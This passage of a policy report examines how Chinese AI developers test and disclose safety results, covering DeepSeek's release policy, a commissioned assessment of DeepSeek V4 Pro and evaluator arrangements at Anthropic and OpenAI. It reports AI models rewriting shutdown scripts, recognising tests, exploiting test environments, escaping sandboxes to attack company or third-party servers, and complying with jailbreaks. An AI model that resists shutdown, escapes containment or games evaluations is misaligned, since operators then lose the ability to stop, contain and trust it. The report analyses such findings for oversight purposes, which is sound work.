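| ForesightSafety Bench | Yes | Yes, with the released benchmark |
| MIIT centre's benchmark | No results yet | Not yet |

The lab's work is easier to check than CAICT's. For its 2025 report it used two open-source testing platforms, OpenCompass and the British AI Security Institute's Inspect, and took its hacking puzzles from a public collection called CyBench. A foreign team could download the same version of a Qwen or DeepSeek model and rerun the puzzles. The persuasion experiments would be harder to reproduce because their results partly depend on who takes part.

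CAICT's reports describe the coding test in some detail but don't include its 15,000 items. There are good reasons not to release them all, because developers could train on the questions and criminals could reuse the attacks that worked. CAICT could still give the full set to a few foreign laboratories in confidence, or publish a random sample of a few hundred items with each model's answers. Outsiders could then run the sample on the same 15 models and check whether they get the same grades.

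## What developers publish about their own tests

Developers also run their own tests, but Chinese rules don't require them to publish the results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, tried to measure how often they do so anyway. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

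SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Just nine of the 31 had a result at or before launch, and the other 22 had one only after people could already use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for a particular model.

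### What counts as a model

The percentage of models with published safety results depends on whether each version counts as a separate model. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and may add separate versions for chat or for cheaper computers. Suppose a company releases a model in six sizes, each with a chat version and a basic version, and publishes a safety test of only the largest chat version. Its disclosure rate is one in twelve, or about 8 percent, if every version counts separately, and 100 percent if the whole family counts as one model.

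Smaller versions of a model are usually less capable, so testing the largest one gives a rough upper limit on the harm the others could do. That test is less reliable for judging whether the smaller versions refuse dangerous requests, because safety training may work less well on them.

Counting by family would probably not change the conclusion. Even if all 31 results came from different families, they would cover at least half of the families only if the nine companies had released no more than 62 in almost six years, or about seven each. That seems too few for a company as prolific as Alibaba. If several results came from the same family, the share would be lower.

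The count starts in 2021, when China had no filing procedure for generative AI and its developers had made no joint safety pledge, so a figure for 2026 alone would be a better guide to current practice. The count also includes safety results of any quality, from a one-line refusal score to a long study of whether a model helps with biological weapons, so the number of releases with useful evidence about frontier risks may be well below 31.

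### Tests that stay private

Some of the companies certainly ran tests that they didn't publish, and the others may have too. Any developer that has completed filing has given the CAC a security assessment, which mostly covers the content risks in the national standard.

At least one company, DeepSeek, has reportedly gone further in private by evaluating its models for frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite a September 2025 report by the South China Morning Post, which relied on unnamed sources and could not establish the scope or timing of the tests. Chang and Hsiao say companies keep information about AI risks confidential because the Chinese authorities are cautious.

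DeepSeek has been more open about other awkward subjects, so a general habit of secrecy doesn't fully explain why it kept its frontier-risk results to itself. It disclosed that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers item by item, quotes this disclosure but still finds gaps in what the company says about the sources of its data.

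An outsider can't infer from a missing test result that a model failed or that nobody tested it. In some markets, buyers can make such inferences because they assume the worst about any product without a test result, so companies with good results publish them to stand out. This works badly when about 95 percent of releases come with no safety disclosure, because a company that publishes nothing looks normal. Official caution also gives companies with good results a reason not to publish them.

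### The comparison with American developers

The 3.6 percent figure doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. American companies also release small variants and older models with little documentation, and a fair comparison would count their releases the same way over the same period.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) offers a rougher comparison, grading American and Chinese developers on one scale. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, placed the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) well ahead of a lower group of xAI, Meta, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It found major gaps in the lower group's disclosure of risk assessments, safety frameworks and governance, including whistleblowing policies.

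The three leaders in the index are all American, but two American companies shared the lower group with the three Chinese ones. The institute also criticised Anthropic because its latest round of risk assessment left out a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. The index grades whole companies, so it can't replace a count of American releases. It dates from December 2025 and so doesn't cover the steps that Chinese developers took in 2026.

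### Safety as compliance

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with developers, officials and researchers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These conversations suggest one reason why Chinese developers publish so little. Graylin concluded that China's leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

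A company with this attitude has little reason to publish its tests. Its obligations are to the CAC, and it has met them for the time being once the product gets its filing number.

Several developers replied that American export controls, which limit their access to advanced chips, were partly to blame. They argued that a lab short of computing power has less left for testing and is more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety.

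The argument has some force. Testing an AI agent on long tasks can take a lot of computing power, and practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time away from other work. But the developers have an interest in making this argument, since Chinese contacts asked for companies to be removed from American restriction lists more often than they asked for anything else. A chip shortage also can't explain why a company doesn't publish the results of a test it has finished, because publishing them takes almost no computing power.

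Triolo left the same conference more optimistic. He saw a major change in Chinese thinking on safety since 2025 and a growing network of organisations able to test advanced models. But his main examples were institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab, so his account doesn't contradict Graylin's less flattering account of the companies. Both accounts are based on conversations with mostly unnamed people, and companies may have changed their practices since July.

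### The industry's safety commitments

Chinese developers had already promised to go beyond compliance. In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The following month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in a commentary that concern about risk was growing alongside Chinese companies' technical breakthroughs.

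According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the text closely mirrors the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that the companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks.

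At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies restated the Chinese commitments under the name of CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, did not sign this stronger version. It had signed the first one, so its absence doesn't amount to a refusal to make safety promises.

Of these promises, the Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because they called for published policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies by August 2025. AI Frontiers called compliance with the commitments patchy worldwide and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. One of those signatories, Z.AI, has since made some progress by helping Concordia AI write its framework for open-weight models.

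The December 2024 commitments are harder to check. The SemiAnalysis count is only indirect evidence, since a company could keep a promise to test its models without publishing the results. The alliance that released the commitments could ask the signatories for proof, but it is the industry's own association.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek made much more specific promises on 3 December 2026, about a week after an outside assessment it had paid for came out. Its 12-page policy summary covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy also refers to the red lines in the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. None of the four areas has its own category in the national standard, so the policy goes well beyond what filing requires.

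According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek plans three kinds of tests, which measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well protective measures work. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) illustrates the difference between the first two with the example that a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

The policy requires separate approvals for online services and downloadable weights. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the guardrails that protect its online service. This is the right test for an open-weight model, but the public record of CAC's filing process doesn't show whether officials run a similar test.

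The conditions for releasing weights depend on how the new model compares with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a phased release and approval by the ethics committee |
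| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally |

DeepSeek's policy sets conditions for future releases, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The policy cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded.

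### How DeepSeek would class one model

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model and gives it 100 hacking tasks. The strongest open-weight model solves 50 of them, the best closed model solves 80, and DeepSeek's solves 60. In the other three risk areas, the new model is weaker than the best open-weight model. (These numbers are only an illustration, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits.)

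The model is then L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. DeepSeek classes each of the four areas separately, so the L2 conditions apply, whereas an average might have hidden the model's skill at hacking. DeepSeek could offer the model online once it had approved that channel. To release the weights, it would also have to analyse how close the model came to the red line for cyberattacks, reduce the risk, consider a phased release and get the committee's approval.

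Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model before DeepSeek has decided, and that model solves 65 of the tasks. DeepSeek's model then drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although it is as good at hacking as before.

The case for this rule is that criminals could already download the rival's model, so releasing a weaker one would add little danger. But the threshold rises with every strong release, including DeepSeek's own. If several developers adopted the same rule, each could correctly say that its model was no more dangerous than one already available, while publicly available models kept getting more capable. The red line is supposed to prevent this by setting an absolute limit, but an L1 model doesn't need a red-line analysis.

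Comparison with closed models could also lead DeepSeek to put its own model in a stricter tier than necessary. DeepSeek can test its own model without guardrails, but a rival's closed model will usually have filters that block some hacking tasks, which would make the rival model look weaker than it is.

### What an outsider could observe

The most visible part of the process will be the model card, the document that accompanies a release. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's future cards will state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. Outsiders will be able to check whether a card includes this statement.

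Once the weights are public, anyone can also repeat tests like DeepSeek's without guardrails. If a model card put a model in L1 for cyberattacks and a foreign laboratory found that it beat every earlier open-weight model at hacking, DeepSeek would have to explain the difference. This check is possible only after release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights.

The public won't see how the most important decisions are made. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the required records as traceable, but they are internal. If DeepSeek offers a model online and never releases the weights, outsiders won't know whether it withheld them because it found a danger or because it wanted customers to pay for the service.

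The ethics committee is also internal. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts take part only when the company invites them. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester. But the committee that approves the riskiest releases includes people from the product team, and everyone involved works for the same company.

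The conditions that ChinaTechNews lists for an L2 release don't include an outside test. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which measures American and Chinese models against the code, explains that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. Companies are exempt if the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, for example to the version with the fewest protections.

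DeepSeek calls its policy an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), and no outside body is responsible for enforcing it. 刘 writes that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will strictly follow their own safety rules when those rules conflict with commercial interests. Graylin reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, so officials who held back one of its models would be acting against a company the state has invested in.

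### Staged releases and withheld abilities

Other Chinese developers also became more cautious in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Z.AI was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. ByteDance set up a new safety department around the same time.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited group or offers it online before making it more widely available. This lets the developer look for misuse while it can still change the model or cut off a user, which it can't do after releasing the weights. Outsiders can see when each stage begins, but not what the developer found in between. A developer may also delay a release for commercial reasons, since customers who can't download a model have to pay to use it online. Lab leaders at the World AI Conference said Alibaba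 had kept some of its models closed for business reasons.

Moonshot's limits are easier to check, because a tester can ask Kimi for help with attacks and count the refusals. The result would apply only to the version tested, and if the limits are filters on Moonshot's servers, it would not apply to downloaded copies.

These steps mainly address misuse by people. In May 2026, Concordia AI, which monitors leading models, found that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

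MiniMax has published the most alarming results from its own tests. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the company's new M4 model broke modern encryption schemes that, as far as was publicly known, nobody had broken before. The model also found many serious unknown flaws in widely used software. In tests, it combined several flaws to escape its restricted environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company strengthened in response. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a few Chinese research institutions that meet its compliance requirements.

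MiniMax's test results deserve more weight than a developer's assurance that its model is harmless, because they could bring the company unwelcome attention from regulators. But they are also good advertising for a company that wants customers to think its model is powerful. Foreign laboratories can't check the results on the restricted version, which is available only to institutions in China. If MiniMax releases the weights of the public version, those laboratories could at least test whether the withheld abilities are gone or whether further training brings them back.

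## What a commissioned private assessment of DeepSeek found

A developer that tests its own model decides what the public learns. DeepSeek gave up part of that control in 2026 by paying Concordia AI, the private safety group in Beijing, to assess its flagship model. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It fills a gap left by Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report, which included neither DeepSeek nor any new tests of biological and chemical risks.

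### The model and the tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026, according to the news article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the model replaced a preview version and has an MIT licence, so anyone can download and modify it.

Concordia AI compared the August model with its April predecessor and with three rivals: Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It used standard benchmarks and red-teaming, and tested the model with and without added guardrails.

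The testers also checked for problems that could distort the scores, such as benchmark questions leaking into the training data, and read the test logs for refusals and shortcuts. A model that refuses a hacking puzzle gets no points for it, so it looks incapable when it may only be unwilling.

| Risk area | What V4 Pro 0813 did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helped users find and exploit software flaws | Could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
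| Biological | Beat human baselines on some benchmarks; could help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences | Less capable than the leading models |
| Chemical | Showed substantial knowledge of chemistry | Did not lead in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Manipulation | Avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more than the April version, but clearly less than other models | Its covert attempts were easier to spot than before |
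| Loss of control | Rewrote shutdown scripts in some tests | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

Concordia AI concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It was most concerned about misuse for cyberattacks and in biology. The release policy DeepSeek published about a week later would put a model with these results in the lowest tier.

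The comparison will age quickly. It doesn't include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, which the American evaluator METR had assessed by late September.

### Resistance to shutdown

An operator can use a small program called a shutdown script to stop an AI agent. V4 Pro rewrote these scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

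The model may have treated the script as one more obstacle to finishing its task, so this doesn't show that it has anything like a wish to survive. But an operator who relies on such a script has the same problem whatever the cause.

Concordia AI's summary of the assessment gives these percentages but not the number of cases. If each setting had 50 cases, the model rewrote the script 20 times without guardrails and six times with them. The margins of error would be about 14 and 9 percentage points, so the exact rates would be uncertain, but chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

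Another Chinese group, the safety firm Fangcun AI, found a similar weakness a month earlier. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but that the firm's tests found it could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring and obey deceptive instructions in lengthy tasks. Because two groups reached similar results, a simple mistake by either is less likely, though they may have used similar tests with the same flaws.

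### Deliberate attacks and guardrails

Concordia AI also tested the model's protections against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each reply to improve the next attempt. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area.

Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the drops of 40 to 65 points were measured without guardrails, then the guardrails restored less than half of the lost points in at least one area.

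For an open-weight model, the results without guardrails matter most, because a criminal who downloads the model won't add any. Concordia AI makes the related point that a less capable model isn't necessarily safer to release. A model that is slightly worse at hacking but easily persuaded to do it could help an attacker more than a stronger model that keeps refusing.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro with guardrails on was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek is most likely to quote this result. The summary doesn't specify whether the other models also had guardrails, and if they didn't, the comparison favours DeepSeek.

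### When the model recognises the test

Concordia AI urges caution about some of its own results because the logs often showed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, on two well-known tests. These were Agentic-Misalignment, which puts an AI agent in situations where it might act against its operator, and Shutdown-Resistance. The shutdown figures are therefore among the least certain in the assessment.

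The 40 percent figure may be too low, because a model that recognises a test might behave well when observed, or too high, because the model might take the test for a puzzle that it is expected to solve by rewriting the script.

Suppose the model recognised the test in half of the cases. If it rewrote the script in 60 percent of those cases and 20 percent of the others, the average would be 40 percent, and the model would be safer in real use than that average suggests. If the rates were reversed, the average would be the same, but the model would be more dangerous in real use than it suggests. Publishing separate rates would help, although testers can only detect awareness that the model puts into words.

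The testers also noticed that the model sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. They found few exact shortcuts, so this probably didn't inflate the capability scores much. But an agent that behaves this way in a test may also try to get around a company's security rules.

### When the tests took place

The assessment appeared about 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model. Concordia AI's summary doesn't date the tests, but they included GLM 5.3. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that model's staged release on 10 September, so at least some of the comparisons probably took place in late August or later.

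By November, the findings could no longer affect the decision to release the weights, but they could still help companies choose guardrails for the model and help DeepSeek improve its next one.

Other developers have brought in outside testers at an earlier stage. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testing before release can lead the developer to change the model, but it also gives the developer more opportunity to influence the result, because the tester usually needs its permission to access the model.

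### What DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Concordia AI told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to Stan's account of the newspaper's report. The two sides fixed the payment in advance, and it didn't depend on the outcome.

These terms are good because a company that can block reports can commission several and publish only the most flattering one. DeepSeek had to accept the risk of a bad result before it knew the findings, some of which are bad.

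A fixed fee still leaves a financial conflict of interest, because an assessor may hope for a contract to test the next model. Other developers who might become clients can also read the report and see how harshly the assessor judged a customer. But the assessor also has an incentive to be strict, since a developer gains little from hiring an assessor that nobody believes. Which incentive is stronger depends partly on how much of Concordia AI's income comes from developers, and the summary doesn't give the size of the fee.

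Outsiders also have only Concordia AI's account of the contract's terms, because DeepSeek didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Publishing the contract would be an easy way to verify them.

The assessment's biggest limitation is access. Concordia AI ran black-box tests through an API and didn't examine DeepSeek's training records, its internal tests or how its engineers use the model. DeepSeek had already put the weights online, so any competent laboratory could have run similar tests without asking DeepSeek. METR did this with earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those assessments as having "no company involvement".

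DeepSeek paid for a broad and expensive set of tests, but there is no sign that the testers had more access than the public. This may also explain why DeepSeek could easily give up the right to review the findings, since a report based on public access contains few company secrets.

### Concordia AI's position

Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, and Stan calls it a consultancy. Neither label shows whether it is legally a company or a registered non-profit, or who pays for its other work. Only a non-profit would normally need an official sponsor. Concordia AI's website lists consulting among its main activities, alongside research, policy work and events.

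Concordia AI has close ties to Shanghai AI Lab, with which it wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, spoke at a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July 2026. Zhou also leads TC260's AI safety working group, so Concordia AI has reason to stay on good terms with people who write the official standards.

Concordia AI also works with DeepSeek's competitors. In the same month that it published the DeepSeek assessment, it released its framework for open-weight models, written with staff from Z.AI. Brian Tse of Concordia AI is an author of both documents. Concordia AI was comparing a client's model with a partner's, and there is no obvious way to tell whether either relationship affected the result.

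Such ties are common in a small field, and few people without them would have the skills to do the work. Concordia AI cites its selection by the European AI Office as evidence of its expertise. In 2026 the office chose it and 19 other organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. The selection criteria included experience in evaluating general-purpose models, but attending the workshop isn't accreditation.

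The assessment's findings are better evidence of independence than any of this. China's best-known AI company paid for the work, and Concordia AI still published a finding that one of the company's models, which it named, resisted shutdown 40 percent of the time.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI also tests models without being hired to. In 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it was the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The DeepSeek assessment covered the same risks plus manipulation.

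The platform combines benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis. It runs the same tests on every developer's models to fix two problems its founders saw: developers' own assessments follow no common standard, and one-off outside tests don't show whether risks are rising or falling.

The platform's results for 2026 are not reassuring. They were the basis for Concordia AI's finding in May that safety against loss of control was stagnating. The platform launched its second version on 19 July, and on 12 August AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from changes in the tests between versions, so its size is less reliable than its direction.

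That update came out the day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813. Later updates could be used to check the commissioned assessment. If Concordia AI rated the model much more harshly on its platform than in its paid report, readers would have reason to ask why.

Developers can't opt out of the platform, an advantage that no contracted assessment can provide. CAICT's 2026 round of tests relies on companies to register, and DeepSeek chose which of its models Concordia AI would assess for pay. On the platform, Concordia AI picks the models and the timing, though it still has to fund the work and may not want to offend companies that could hire it.

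### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

American developers have recently given some evaluators much more access than Concordia AI had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

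OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

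| | Concordia AI and DeepSeek | METR and Anthropic | Transluce and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fixed fee | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Black-box, through an API | Employee-like | A few models, including at least one that is internal only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
| Developer's control over the report | None | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
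| Openness about restrictions | No redactions to disclose | METR can disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

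The extra access matters most for loss of control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't see through an API. By this standard, Concordia AI could establish how V4 Pro behaves but not whether DeepSeek would notice if one of its agents misbehaved.

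However, a company that gives an assessor access may also limit what the assessor can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central points. Redactions were lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four American companies. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so.

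METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The DeepSeek assessment drew on no internal risk report, so it could not check the developer's own claims in this way.

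Outsiders who want to verify a result themselves may prefer Concordia AI's approach, because anyone can download V4 Pro and try to repeat the shutdown tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's work there. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Some critics doubt that the American evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR is more independent than Concordia AI in that it takes no fee, but friendships and dependence on continued access can also discourage criticism.

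### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that talking can be risky. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides' accounts.

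OpenAI's investigation concluded that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak says the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In a public letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

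The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, an employee who watched the episode might hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward.

The agreements that OpenAI signed five weeks later include rules for such conversations. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish information from talks with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

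### What a contract can't supply

DeepSeek and Concordia AI could copy most of the American terms. DeepSeek could open its training records, let Concordia AI test the next model before release, and allow it to list every request DeepSeek refused. None of this would require a new law, although a Chinese company might want official approval before showing outsiders its internal data.

The public response to a broken promise is harder to copy. When OpenAI dismissed the researchers, The Wall Street Journal broke the story, the researchers published their letter and the company had to defend itself the same day. When OpenAI announced its evaluators, Mowshowitz pointed out that they had less access than the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. This pressure let outsiders see where OpenAI's actions differed from its promises, though it didn't get the researchers their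 jobs back or force the company to grant full access.

American state officials and campaigners add another kind of pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI before they allowed it to restructure. One requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, has published an update on the agreements. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

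DeepSeek faces some press scrutiny. A Hong Kong newspaper reported on the Concordia AI assessment, and Reuters covered Fangcun AI's tests. But if DeepSeek had privately pressed Concordia AI to soften a finding, a DeepSeek employee who knew about it would have no whistleblower law to rely on, because the clause that would protect them exists only in a scholars' draft. A mainland newspaper would have to consider how officials might react to the story, and no independent campaign group could easily take up the case.

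Readers therefore have to rely more on Concordia AI's word that DeepSeek kept its side of the agreement than they would on a similar statement from METR or Transluce. There is no sign that DeepSeek interfered, and the unfavourable results suggest that it didn't. But DeepSeek's promise binds only DeepSeek, so the contract would offer no protection if an official asked Concordia AI to leave something out, and Concordia AI might not be free to tell its readers.

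## What tests from outside China can and cannot show

Chinese officials can't make a laboratory in London or Washington drop a finding, and foreign testers don't need a developer's permission to test a model once it has released the model's weights. The most active of these testers is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It is now called NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published the results below as CAISI.

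### The main foreign tests

Private security firms tested DeepSeek R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), Palo Alto Networks found it fairly easy to get DeepSeek to break its guardrails. Enkrypt AI found R1 four times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code.

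In September 2025, CAISI published a much larger comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It has since tested newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, one of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST also lists a later publication on Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

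| Published | Model | Weights public at the time? | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Yes | Complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 8 percent for American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English | Similar to DeepSeek R1-0528 in Chinese |
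| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Overall capability about eight months behind | Leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Resisted all publicly known hijacking attacks, but never refused to help build software exploits | Probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best released closed models |

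DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 Pro as competitive with the leading American models. CAISI found that the model did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software engineering test. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick only the ones on which the model did badly.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of Moonshot's model, covered only cyberattacks. It used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a version of the software with that flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

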